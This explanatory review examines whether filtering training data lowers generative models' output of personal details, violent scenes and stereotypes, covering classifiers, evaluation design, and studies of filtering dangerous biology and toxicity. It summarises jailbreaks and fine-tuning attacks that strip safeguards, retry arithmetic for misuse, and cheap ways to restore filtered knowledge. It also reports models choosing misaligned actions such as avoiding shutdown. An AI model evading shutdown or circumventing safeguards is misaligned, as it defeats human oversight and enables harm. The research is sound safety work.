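# Does screening training data make generative AI less likely to output personal names, violent scenes or biased terms?

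## The claim and how it can be tested

Developers screen training data by removing, masking or rewriting unwanted items before they train a model on it. Many call this filtering. They apply it to generators, which are models that produce text, images or video, usually in response to a written instruction called a prompt. The unwanted material ranges from home addresses and phone numbers to pornography, gore and racial abuse. Developers expect a model trained on less of this material to produce less of it.

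Screening training data is routine. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes filtering that reduces personal information in the training data and classifiers that limit harmful and explicit material. Google's *Imagen 4 Model Card* lists the removal of violent images and the filtering of captions that contain personal details. Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Image-2.6 / 2.6-Flash* (2026) describes safety classifiers applied to a collection of more than a billion images. However, Microsoft's *MAI Image 2.6 Model Card* says one should assume that image models can produce harmful content despite data filtering.

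Researchers disagree about how much screening achieves. Some want harmful material removed before training begins, some want models to learn from it under guidance, and others think screening alone leaves too many other ways for a model to produce the same output. They disagree partly about the facts and partly because they use the same words for different measurements.

### How generators learn

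A text generator learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a stretch of text. It assigns a probability to every possible token. If the actual next token had a low probability, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the strengths of its internal connections, to raise that probability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that the model picks up patterns from the examples rather than following rules written by hand. After enough adjustments, the weights hold grammar, facts, common phrasings and some passages word for word. The ability to reproduce a specific string or image from the training data is called memorisation.

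Image generators commonly learn to turn noise into pictures. In flow matching, a current method that *Pooling Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion* (2026) sets out, the developer takes a training image x and a field of random noise ε and mixes them:

x_t = (1 − t)ε + t·x

The mixture goes from pure noise at t = 0 to the clean image at t = 1. The model takes the mixture as input and learns to predict x − ε, the direction from the noise to the image. To make a new image, the software starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted direction in small steps.

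A separate network called the text encoder steers those steps towards what the user typed. It converts the prompt into lists of numbers, which the image network takes as an extra input. According to *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (2025), Stable Diffusion, a widely used image model, encodes the prompt, starts from random noise, removes noise in typically 50 rounds, and decodes the result into pixels. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard approach as freezing a ready-made text encoder and training only the network that removes the noise. The encoder therefore keeps whatever it learned elsewhere about the word "stabbing", even if the developer removes every violent picture from the image collection.

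Pretraining is the first, large-scale round of training, and it produces a base model. A base text model simply continues whatever text it receives. Post-training then shapes its behaviour, for instance by fine-tuning it on chosen examples or rewarding answers that people prefer. When a chatbot declines a request, the cause is usually post-training or a separate filter around the model, so a refusal is weak evidence of what the pretraining data contained.

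### Screening methods and their errors

*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found eight kinds of strategy for keeping harmful text out of training data, from relying on a few reputable sources to applying unexplained in-house safety policies. Most developers did not release the scripts needed to repeat the filtering.

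The simplest tool is a blocklist, a list of words used to remove any sentence or page that contains one of them. The makers of C4, a large web-text dataset, used a list of sexual vocabulary known as the Shutterstock lexicon. Such a list ignores context, so it can remove a sex-education page along with pornography. A more flexible tool is a classifier, a trained model that scores each item so that the developer can remove those above a chosen threshold. *Apertus* (2025) documents an open language model whose developers trained toxicity classifiers for nine languages and removed the highest-scoring 5% of documents in each. Because this cut-off is a fixed percentage, two languages both lose 5% of their documents even if the web pages in one are twice as abusive as those in the other.

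Filtering tools differ widely in how much they remove. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that, on the same web samples, the Shutterstock list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. Perspective API, a free toxicity scorer from Google's Jigsaw unit, removed about 0.1% of each.

Developers can also check each image against a register of hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from known illegal images. This check finds only images that somebody has already catalogued. Creţu and colleagues report that the curators of LAION-5B, a dataset of captioned images, used hashes and keywords to remove known child abuse images.

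Other methods keep the document but edit it. Scrubbing deletes personal details, such as names and email addresses, or replaces them with placeholders. Rewriting changes more of the text. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) presents a pipeline in which developers generate new versions of harmful passages. These explain the harm while preserving the historical or scientific facts in the originals.

All of these tools flag some harmless text and miss some harmful text. Precision and recall measure these errors. Suppose a developer has 1,000 web pages, 40 of them harmful, and a classifier flags 50 pages, 32 of which are harmful. Precision is the fraction of flagged pages that are harmful, 32 out of 50, or 64%. Recall is the fraction of harmful pages that were flagged, 32 out of 40, or 80%. The developer deletes the 50 flagged pages, 18 of them harmless, and trains on the other 950, which still include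 8 harmful ones. A lower threshold might flag 90 pages and find 38 of the 40 harmful ones. Recall would rise to 95%, but precision would drop to 42%, and the developer would lose 52 harmless pages. *Safety Pretraining* deliberately favored recall by scoring text with two methods and keeping the higher score.

Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) built a filter for web text and published the intermediate steps in *Towards Safer Pretraining*. To the usual labels of safe and toxic, they added a middle label, "Topical", for pages that discuss a harm without promoting it. They did so because a page about suicide prevention shares much of its vocabulary with a page that romanticises suicide. The three labels apply separately to hate and violence, ideological harm (misinformation, for example), sexual content, illegal activity and self-inflicted harm.

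The team first gave GPT-4 Omni, an OpenAI language model, a deliberately over-inclusive instruction to cut a million random pages to about 50,000 candidates. It drew on these for a test set of 491 pages, which two in-house specialists labelled by hand. The team also refined a stricter instruction until it reached 87% precision and 79% recall on toxic pages, compared with 80% and 51% for Perspective API. It used the stricter instruction to label three million pages, and trained and tested HarmFormer, a far lighter classifier that could run over a whole corpus, on 258,000 of them.

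HarmFormer's overall precision was 88% and its recall was 81%. The recall figure measures agreement with test labels from the GPT-4 Omni instruction, which had missed about a fifth of what the specialists marked as toxic. The team had also removed some safe pages to balance the data. Harmful pages are rarer on the raw web, so precision would be lower there if the classifier wrongly flagged the same share of harmless pages. It did much worse on hate and violence, with 59% precision and 44% recall, and many of the false alarms were pages that only reported an incident.

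Mendu and colleagues also measured how much toxic text keyword filters miss. Their instruction marked 4.1% of pages as toxic in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, compared with 2.1% in C4 and 3.9% in FineWeb, two datasets whose makers had already screened them by keyword. The team worked only in English. They did not train a generator on the filtered text, so they did not measure how their filter affects a generator's output.

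A filter also works only on the kinds of content it was built to detect. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran two blocklists and two toxicity classifiers over Common Crawl sentences. They then ran Llama Guard, a model for detecting unsafe text, on the sentences that none of the four filters had flagged. Privacy accounted for 34% of its unsafe labels, and none of the four filters is designed to detect private information. The filters also flagged text that people would keep. Two student annotators would have kept 88.5% of the flagged text in a sample of 500 sentences, though the sample deliberately over-represented cases on which the systems disagreed.

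### Names, scenes and terms

If a model invents a "Maria Rossi" for a short story, it harms nobody's privacy. If it outputs that name with a real Maria Rossi's address, the harm comes from linking the two, and the model probably memorised a passage that contained both. A screener can at least look for such passages in the training data.

A model can depict a violent scene even if no training picture shows one. For example, it could learn about knives, people and red liquids from cooking photographs and combine them. This ability to combine separately learned things into something new is called composition, and it is why Creţu and colleagues consider it insufficient to remove only images of the unwanted content from the training data.

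"Biased terms" include both slurs, which a blocklist can contain, and stereotypes, which are associations between ordinary words. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Italy is known for being full of lazy people", which its test pairs with the same sentence using "diligent" instead of "lazy". A blocklist could not sensibly include "Italy" or "lazy". The test compares the probabilities that a model assigns to the two sentences, and a score above 50% over many such pairs means that the model favours the stereotype. Unlike a count of bad outputs, this score is best at 50%, not zero. A fall from 60% to 50% is an improvement, but a further fall to 40% means that the model now favours the sentences that contradict the stereotype.

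### Fixing the prompts and the judge

A generator's rate of unsafe output depends on the prompt. Mendu and colleagues gave the same six base models the openings of web passages to continue, and used the same labeller to classify the results. On average, the results were toxic 9.6% of the time after safe openings, 12.3% after topical openings and 76.2% after toxic ones. The last figure partly reflects the method, since the labeller read the toxic opening together with the continuation.

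The result depends just as much on the judge, the classifier or person that decides whether an output counts as unsafe. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) tested a safety instruction for medical chatbots and had two AI judges score the same responses. The instruction cut unsafe answers by 24.7 percentage points according to the first judge and 13.1 according to the second. The first judge marked 1,147 responses unsafe that the second passed, and the reverse happened 15 times. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) finds that language models judge explicit harms such as violence better than bad advice in fields such as finance. Stereotypes are rarely explicit, so they may be harder to judge than gore.

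Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, give definitions for image models that serve equally well for text. The unsafe share of a training set is

p = U / N

where N is the number of training items and U the number that a stated labeller marks as unsafe. In their original image collection, 96,000 of 7.94 million images carried that mark, so p was 1.2%. The unsafe output rate is

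q = Pr[judge flags y]

where y is an output of the model on a prompt drawn at random from a stated distribution. To estimate q, a tester draws, say, 1,000 prompts, generates one output for each and counts the flags. If the judge flags 180, q is about 18%, with a margin of error of some 2.4 points either way from sampling alone.

The claim is that lowering p lowers q for a given labeller, judge and set of prompts. The labeller matters because p = 0 means only that the labeller found nothing more. In the example of the 950 remaining pages, p is zero by the classifier's count, but 8 of the pages are harmful. The value of q at p = 0 is the residual rate. It may come from items the labeller missed or from composition, and we can't tell which from the rate alone.

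Deleting unsafe items lowers both their number (U) and their share of the dataset (p), so an experiment that only deletes items cannot show which of the two drives the rate of unsafe output (q). The difference matters to a developer with a growing dataset, because adding harmless items lowers p but leaves U unchanged.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test of screening requires training models from scratch, with the same design and settings, on datasets that differ only in the screened items, as Friedrich and colleagues did for images. Comparing two released models cannot isolate the effect of screening, because they differ in size, design and training settings, and their makers rarely publish the data. Training a finished model further on clean data does not test screening either, because that model has already learned from the unwanted material. For image models, researchers also need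 to report which frozen text encoder they used and keep it the same across models.

Screening shrinks the dataset, which can change a model's behaviour by itself. Matched removal controls for this by training another model with the same amount of harmless data removed, as *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) does with small language models. If that model changes as much as the screened one, the content of the deleted items was not the cause. Ideally, the harmless items removed should match the screened-out items in source and length. Abusive text tends to come from forums and comment threads, so deleting it also removes a style of writing, and removing a random sample of harmless encyclopedia articles would not control for that.

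Chance can produce large differences between models trained on the same data. A number called the seed determines a model's random starting weights and the random order of its training data. Yahia and colleagues compared ten language models that differed only in their seeds. On one common test of stereotypes, the overall scores lay within 3.94 percentage points of each other, but the scores for stereotypes about physical appearance were spread over 19.44 points. An experimenter who trained one screened and one unscreened model and saw a ten-point drop in that category would therefore have very little evidence that screening caused it. Repeating the training with several seeds addresses this problem, but it is expensive and many experimenters skip it.

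The test needs several judges, and none of them should be the tool that did the screening. If a filter misses veiled insults, they stay in the training data and the model learns them. If the same tool then grades the model, it misses them again and gives the model a better score than it should. Perspective API has been used for both jobs. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study it, and counted 29 that used it to filter training data and 61 that used it to evaluate language models. Independent judges should rank the models in the same order, but they need not agree on the level of q. The four that Friedrich and colleagues used differed by a factor of about two.

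A judge should also stay the same over time. Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw retrained Perspective without notice. When other researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with the later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%, and a ranking of 37 language models changed order. Soon researchers won't be able to rescore text with Perspective at all, because Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day.

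Results for ordinary prompts and for unsafe prompts, those written to draw out unsafe content, should be reported separately because the combined rate depends on the mix of prompts. For example, a hypothetical model might produce unsafe output for 1% of ordinary prompts and 20% of unsafe ones, and screening might halve the second rate without changing the first. On a test with 90% unsafe prompts, the overall unsafe output rate, q, would fall from 18.1% to 9.1%. In traffic with only 1% unsafe prompts, it would fall from 1.19% to 1.09%. OpenAI states that the prompts behind its safety figures do not represent normal use.

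Finally, the tester has to measure both the base model and the post-trained version, since most people only use the latter. The effect of post-training is hard to predict. Yahia and colleagues found that overall bias scores stayed fairly stable through it, whereas Friedrich and colleagues saw unsafe output rates rise after fine-tuning on harmless images. Both measurements should exclude any filters that a company adds around the model. OpenAI reports that its main new image model, tested with such filters, showed an unsafe image in response to 1.09% of its test prompts. The filters had blocked another 21.9%, so a reader can't tell from the 1.09% what screening the training data contributed.

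### Repeated tries

A rate per output can mislead for another reason: a person who wants an unsafe image can simply try again. If each try succeeds with probability r, all n tries fail with probability (1 − r)^n, so the chance of at least one unsafe output is

1 − (1 − r)^n

Creţu and colleagues measure how hard a model is to misuse by using this formula to find the smallest n that reaches a chosen chance of success. For a hypothetical model with r = 20%, the chance is 94.5% after 13 tries and passes 95% on the 14th. If screening halves r to 10%, reaching 95% takes 29 tries. An image takes seconds to make on a graphics processor, so the halving adds a few minutes at most for a determined user. r would have to fall to 1% to raise the number of tries to around 300.

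The halving matters more for people who come across such images by accident. If ordinary users send a million prompts and 0.2% of the outputs are violent, halving that rate means they see a thousand fewer violent images.

The formula assumes that the tries are independent and that r is the same for each. This holds if every try uses fresh noise and a fresh prompt drawn at random from the same distribution. It fails when someone repeats a single prompt, because some prompts work far better than others. If half of all prompts succeeded 19% of the time and the other half 1% of the time, the average would still be 10%, but a user who picked one prompt at random and repeated it 29 times would have a 63% chance of success instead of 95%. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examines attempts to get harmful answers out of leading language models with 159 prompts. Success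 rates varied so much between prompts that, for most of the models, the average success rate rose much more slowly with repeated tries than the formula implies. A user who rewords the prompt after each failure also breaks the assumption, but may need fewer tries than the formula gives.

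## The view that harmful material should be removed before training

Training a chatbot to decline questions about nerve agents leaves what it learned about them in its weights, and people have found many ways to extract that knowledge. Deleting the relevant documents before pretraining avoids this problem, unless the model can learn the same things from the remaining documents. The research group EleutherAI argues in its blog post *Deep Ignorance* that eliminating such data "should be the first step" in keeping dangerous abilities out of a model.

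### The argument

This view assumes that a model cannot provide information it has not learned. In EleutherAI's example, a model that has not learned how to make a bomb would be of little use to a bomber, even if it never refused a request. Jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's refusals, would not help the bomber either.

This view also assumes that refusals are easier to undo than ignorance. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind EleutherAI's post, reports that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning are enough to break existing safeguards. Someone who wants to restore missing knowledge has to find the material and teach it to the model. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) adds that once a base model has a capability, "it is extremely hard to remove it". This matters most for open-weight models,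 because anyone can download the weights and the developer cannot monitor or recall the copies.

Finally, O'Brien and colleagues point out that the developer decides what goes into the training data, whereas the risks of an open-weight model depend partly on the resources and goals of strangers. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic describe filtering in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* as a way to "tackle this risk at its source". The developer's control is limited, however, because it can only delete the harmful documents it can find. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes getting high-quality labels at scale as a critical challenge for filtering, but O'Brien and colleagues regard better filters as a tractable engineering problem.

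A model trained without harmful material also lacks that knowledge when a vaccine researcher needs it. A developer could train a separate model for each group of users, but Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, consider that too expensive for the largest models. They propose storing knowledge of each sensitive subject in its own module, which the developer can switch off for most users.

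Nobody in this group claims that filtering is enough. Both O'Brien and colleagues and Rathi and Radford recommend it as one safeguard among several.

### How much knowledge filtering removes

The experiments behind this view concern dangerous technical knowledge, or a harmless stand-in for it. Chen and colleagues filtered text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They tried six kinds of classifier and tested most of them on harmful and harmless documents that a language model had written. They scored the classifiers by F1, an average of precision and recall that is high only if both are high. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large language model working from written instructions, scored 0.96, but running it over a whole pretraining corpus would have cost too much. The team instead chose a much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, which scored 0.94.

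They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. They drew the filtered dataset from a larger pool so that both had the same number of documents. The test was WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge related to such weapons. Filtering cut accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%, with a margin of 0.4 points on each figure. A model that guesses among four options scores 25%, so the team compared the parts above chance:

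1 − (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 1 − 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 33%

The reported 33% reduction is therefore a drop of 2.9 percentage points. The unfiltered model did not score far above guessing, and the filtered model kept two-thirds of that lead.

Lowering the classifier's threshold removes more weapons-related text but also more ordinary chemistry and biology, and the team found that aggressive filtering hurt performance most in these subjects. At 0.939, the threshold that produced the 33% figure, they saw no significant drop in natural science, general knowledge, prose or code. Results in mathematics were noisy, rising at some thresholds and falling at others.

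One of their results suggests that a classifier that scores well may still filter poorly. When they added Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the top scorer, as a second step after the small classifier, the trained model did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect this happened because real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents they had used to rank the classifiers.

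O'Brien and colleagues found a larger effect. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, and tried to keep biology that could help someone build a biological weapon out of the training data. A language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 papers on the subject, which gave a blocklist of 6,178 terms. A classifier then decided whether to delete each document that contained at least two of these terms.

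The team's "strong" filter skipped the classifier and deleted everything the blocklist caught. That was 8.42% of the documents in the main part of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final phase, which used more scientific and instructional text. The "weak" filter used the classifier in the final phase only, where it deleted 4.96%. On a labelled test set, the blocklist had a recall of 98% but a precision of only 44%, so more than half of what it flagged there was false positives. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training.

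A model can beat random guessing on WMDP's biology questions without knowing any biology, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly when given only the answer options. They also used a second format, which presents each option separately and counts the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer. They tested the models on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, to check whether they had lost other knowledge. Guessing scores 25% on all three tests.

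| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Biology, options not shown | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |

The filtered models scored at or near chance when the answer options were hidden, but kept at least half of the unfiltered model's advantage over chance when the options were shown. This may be because a model can rule out implausible answers without knowing the right one. Two more models trained with other combinations of the filters scored about the same, so luck in a single training run is unlikely to explain the results, although there was only one unfiltered model for comparison.

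EleutherAI was surprised at how little the lost data mattered and concluded that developers should worry more about filtering too little than too much.

### Filtering single tokens

A document filter must keep or remove an entire article about growing vegetables indoors, even if only one sentence mentions salmonella. Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead. The models they could train were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, the most closely related subject.

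To identify medical tokens, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down a language model's internal activity into thousands of features that each tend to respond to a particular topic. One language model described each feature, another sorted the descriptions into medical and non-medical, and 600 medical features remained after a quality check. The researchers labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. They then spread the label to any adjacent token that activated at least one, and repeated this until no more tokens qualified. They did this to label the whole of a phrase such as "insert the catheter", not just the last word.

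This procedure was too expensive to use on the whole corpus, so the researchers used its labels to train a small classifier. The classifier interprets each word using the text before and after it, which helps distinguish, for example, a medical "virus" from a computer one. Its F1 score on web pages was 0.894.

Rathi and Radford tried two kinds of token filtering. With loss masking, the model reads the medical tokens as context but does not learn to predict them. Removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees the original.

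They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and measured their loss on medical text. Loss is the penalty for giving the actual next token a low probability. Suppose a filtered model has used an amount of computation C and reached a loss of L on medical text, and an unfiltered model can reach L with computation C₀(L). The slowdown is

C / C₀(L)

The largest model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than a seven-thousandth of the computation, a slowdown of more than 7,000 times. For document filtering, the slowdown was about 30 times.

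Loss falls slowly as computation grows, so a moderate gap in loss corresponds to a very large gap in computation. If each tenfold increase in computation cut the loss by 10%, for example, a slowdown of 7,000 would mean a loss about 50% higher. A slowdown of 7,000 does not mean that the model is 7,000 times worse at medicine, or that restoring what is missing would take 7,000 times the computation.

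More direct tests also showed a large effect. The filtered models scored near chance on questions from two sets of medical exams, and one wrote that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Their performance in biology fell slightly, if at all.

The slowdown grew with model size for both document and token filtering, because the filtered models improved more slowly on medical text as they got bigger. Roland and colleagues found the same widening gap between filtered and unfiltered models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse in much larger models, which might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

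They also tested how much labelling errors matter by randomly flipping some of the classifier's labels. Even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by deleting far more text. A large enough model can still learn ordinary abilities from what is left, but its performance drops on all tasks.

### Putting the knowledge back

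O'Brien and colleagues tested whether missing knowledge is hard to restore by fine-tuning their models on papers about the filtered subject, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models improved but still scored below the unfiltered one. The researchers also compared the filtered models with one protected by circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen subject. That protection failed after a little fine-tuning, even on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which did not raise the filtered models' biology scores.

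O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many, since anyone who can run a hundred can probably run thousands. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that the computation to reverse this filter would cost less than $100 for someone who already has suitable text. Getting the text may be harder. The WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and O'Brien and colleagues expect genuinely dangerous material to require more expertise.

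Other experiments found much less resistance. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, trained models with up to a billion parameters on data from which they had removed the documents with the most medical content, which made up a fifth of all tokens. They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until its loss on such papers matched that of a model trained on unfiltered data. For the largest model this took only 0.10 million tokens, about a three-thousandth of what O'Brien and colleagues used. The two teams measured different things, which probably explains part of the gap. A model may pick up the style and vocabulary of medical papers, and so predict them better, well before it can answer questions about their content.

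Glarou and Jaggi also trained the model, at intervals during pretraining, to get worse at predicting some of the removed documents. This raised the number of tokens needed about 20-fold, to 2.09 million, which they still call a small budget.

How much filtering helps also depends on the kind of filter. Rathi and Radford compared their largest filtered models with one that had learned medicine and then undergone unlearning, a post-training procedure meant to erase that knowledge. Restoring the medical ability took 1.5 times as many tokens after document filtering as after unlearning, and 13 times as many after token removal. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute that missing information explains the resistance O'Brien and colleagues measured.

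A user can also supply missing knowledge in the prompt, without any training. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models scored close to chance on the questions alone, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking made the models fail even with the abstract. However, no defence worked when the team both fine-tuned the models and included the abstracts.

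The premise that a model cannot supply what it never learned is weaker for the many chatbots that can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could use the same search tool without the chatbot. EleutherAI also sees an advantage for companies that keep their model weights private, because they could give trusted users access to a database of sensitive material and withhold it from everyone else.

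### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

A model that knows nothing about a subject might not recognise questions about it, so a developer might struggle to teach it to refuse them. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their largest models to refuse common health questions while answering ordinary requests. On new health questions, the model with token removal refused twice as often as the unfiltered model, and it did not refuse noticeably more ordinary requests. The model with loss masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model. The model with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

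Rathi and Radford think that token removal helps because the model only has to tell familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. Consistent with this, the filtered models could still separate medical from non-medical text but struggled to tell neurology papers from infectious disease papers. A developer would have difficulty getting such a model to answer questions about one subject and refuse questions about the other.

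They do not expect the same benefit for toxic text. A model still learns most of the words in an insult from harmless contexts.

### Knowledge and behaviour

O'Brien and colleagues ask why filtering seems to work for biology when earlier attempts to filter toxic text had mixed results, sometimes producing chatbots that were easier to jailbreak. They explain the difference by distinguishing knowledge from propensities, which are behavioral tendencies such as insulting people or going along with harmful requests. Knowledge is "precise in nature" and comes from a small part of the training data, so a model trained without virology papers lacks facts that it cannot guess. Propensities don't require precise knowledge, and a model still has all the words and grammar it needs to insult somebody even if the developer deletes abusive posts from its training data.

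The explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it, and O'Brien and colleagues present it as speculation. They tested it on two 1.7-billion-parameter chatbots from the *Safety Pretraining* project, one trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content and the other on unfiltered text. Fine-tuning on harmful answers made the filtered chatbot harmful almost as easily as the unfiltered one. Prompts containing examples of harmful answers were considerably more effective on the filtered chatbot.

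These results fit the explanation, but they come from smaller models than the biology results, and the data, filter and test were also different. Any of these differences could account for the contrast. The test also measured how well the chatbots complied with harmful requests, not how often they produced abuse, and complying takes some knowledge as well as a tendency not to refuse. A better test would remove specialised papers from one copy of a corpus and abusive text from another, train models of the same size on each, and attack both models in the same way.

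A later experiment found that filtering can change how a model tends to behave. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and used a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI systems, including stories about evil machines. The list flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data. They described situations to the models and asked them to choose between two actions, one of which was misaligned, such as avoiding being shut down. The unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time and the filtered one 31%. On a second set of questions, the figures were 40% and 22%. Adding invented documents about well-behaved AI systems, without any filtering, reduced the rate on the first set from 45% to 9%.

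This does not refute O'Brien and colleagues, who studied whether a safeguard survives an attack. Tice and colleagues measured what the models chose when nobody was attacking them, which is closer to the unsafe output rate, q. A filter could lower that rate for ordinary users and still do little to stop someone determined to raise it.

### From weapons to names, violence and bias

None of these experiments measured personal names, violent scenes or stereotypes. Most measured exam scores or loss, which show what a model can do, not how often it produces something unwanted. Their results are most likely to apply where the unwanted output depends on something that only the removed documents contain.

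A private address fits that condition because it is precise, few documents contain it, and a model cannot work it out from general knowledge. In one respect, the case for removal is stronger for addresses than for weapons, because anyone fine-tuning a missing address back into a model must already have the address.

Pages containing home addresses are harder to find than papers on dangerous viruses, though. The papers share a vocabulary, so a list of 6,178 terms could catch 98% of them, but a page with an address can be about anything. Missing one page can also matter more, because it may contain someone's full address, while a single virology paper covers only a small part of its field. Filtering also doesn't stop a chatbot from finding the page through a web search.

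Violent scenes fit the condition poorly, because a model can compose them from what it learned from harmless pictures. To prevent that, a developer would have to delete ordinary photographs of people and knives. In the medical experiments, filtering hurt the models most in biology, because biology is close to the filtered material. Violent scenes contain the same people and objects as many everyday pictures, so a filter thorough enough to work might do far more damage. The experiments did not measure that damage, because all the models handled only text.

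This view applies least well to stereotypes, such as that of the lazy Italian, because no filter would flag most of the sentences that contribute to them. The closest evidence comes from Tice and colleagues, who weakened an association between AI systems and a kind of behaviour by removing most discussion of AI systems from the training data. Doing the same for Italians would leave a model that knew very little about Italy.

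Token filtering suits slurs better than document filtering does, because slurs are specific strings. A developer could mask the slur in a news report about a hate crime and keep the rest of the report. The model might then never produce the word, but it could still insult the same people in ordinary language.

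## The view that models should learn from harmful material under guidance

A model trained without abusive text can still insult people in ordinary words, and some researchers argue that removing such text also does harm. A model that has seldom seen abuse is worse at recognising it, which matters because companies use language models to moderate online comments. Such a model may also be harder to steer away from abuse after pretraining, because it has no clear internal representation of abuse to suppress.

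These researchers would keep harmful material in the training data and control what the model learns from it. Some leave it unchanged and rely on post-training. Others rewrite it, label it, or let the model read it without learning to imitate it. Most of their evidence concerns toxic language, meaning insults, threats and slurs.

### Recognising abuse and producing it

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 language models with 1.5 billion parameters each to see how choices about pretraining data affect the models. In the toxicity experiments, they used Perspective API to score every document in C4 from 0 to 1, deleted those above a threshold and trained a model on the rest. Their copy of C4 still contained the pages that C4's usual blocklist removes.

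To measure toxic generation, the researchers had each model continue toxic and non-toxic web excerpts, as well as prompts about gender, race and religion, and scored the continuations with Perspective API. To measure recognition, they fine-tuned each model on labelled examples from four collections of offensive and harmless text, then tested it on new examples from the same collections. The changes below are averages over these tests, relative to a model trained on all of C4.

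| Documents removed from C4 | Data kept | Toxic generation | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score above 0.9 | 94.9% | −9.0% | −0.9% |
| Toxicity score above 0.5 | 75.8% | −35.0% | −1.8% |
| Toxicity score above 0.3 | 60.8% | −52.1% | −5.2% |
| Any word on the blocklist | 78.6% | −25.6% | −1.8% |
| Toxicity score below 0.06 | 92.2% | +15.6% | +1.4% |

The strictest filter halved toxic generation. Perspective API both selected the documents and scored the output, so that figure may overstate the filter's effect. The blocklist does not have this problem, and it still cut toxic generation by a quarter.

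The loss in recognition was smaller and less certain. With the strictest filter, most of it was on two collections of deliberately difficult examples, where scores fell from 89.0 to 82.1 and from 84.2 to 75.6. Scores on the two easier collections fell by less than two points. The paper lists results for the unfiltered C4 model twice, and the two scores on one of the easier collections differ by 1.9 points, so changes of that size mean little. The large drops are harder to dismiss, especially since they remained after fine-tuning on labelled abuse.

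Longpre and colleagues did not test a matched removal, but their experiments on the Pile, a collection of text from 22 sources, offer a close comparison. A toxicity filter that deleted 19% of the Pile lowered toxic generation by 26.7% and recognition of toxicity by 1.6%. Removing the code and mathematics, also 19%, changed both by less than 1%, so the drop in toxic generation probably did not come from having less data. The cause of the drop in recognition is less clear, because removing the Pile's general web pages, 27% of the data, lowered recognition by 1.9%. Recognition may depend on varied web text as well as on abusive text.

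The team also tested quality filters, which many developers use to keep pages that resemble reference sources such as Wikipedia and books. These filters raised toxic generation by 7% to 11%. One possible reason is that books score highly on quality but contain more profanity and sex than the Pile's other sources. But removing the highest-quality pages instead also raised toxic generation, by 9.7%, so the content of books can't be the whole explanation. Most of the increase came from the prompts about gender, race and religion, where the measure rose from 3.4 to at most 4.3, each with a margin of error of about 0.6. These results are better evidence that quality filters don't remove toxicity than that they add it.

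Longpre and colleagues concluded that developers should use pretraining to teach a model to recognize toxic text and should curb its toxic output afterwards. They did not test whether this later step works better on a model trained on more toxic text.

### Why abusive text might help

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. Their hypothesis concerns how a language model represents concepts. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. Concepts, or "features", often correspond to directions in that space. There are more features than dimensions, so some directions have to overlap.

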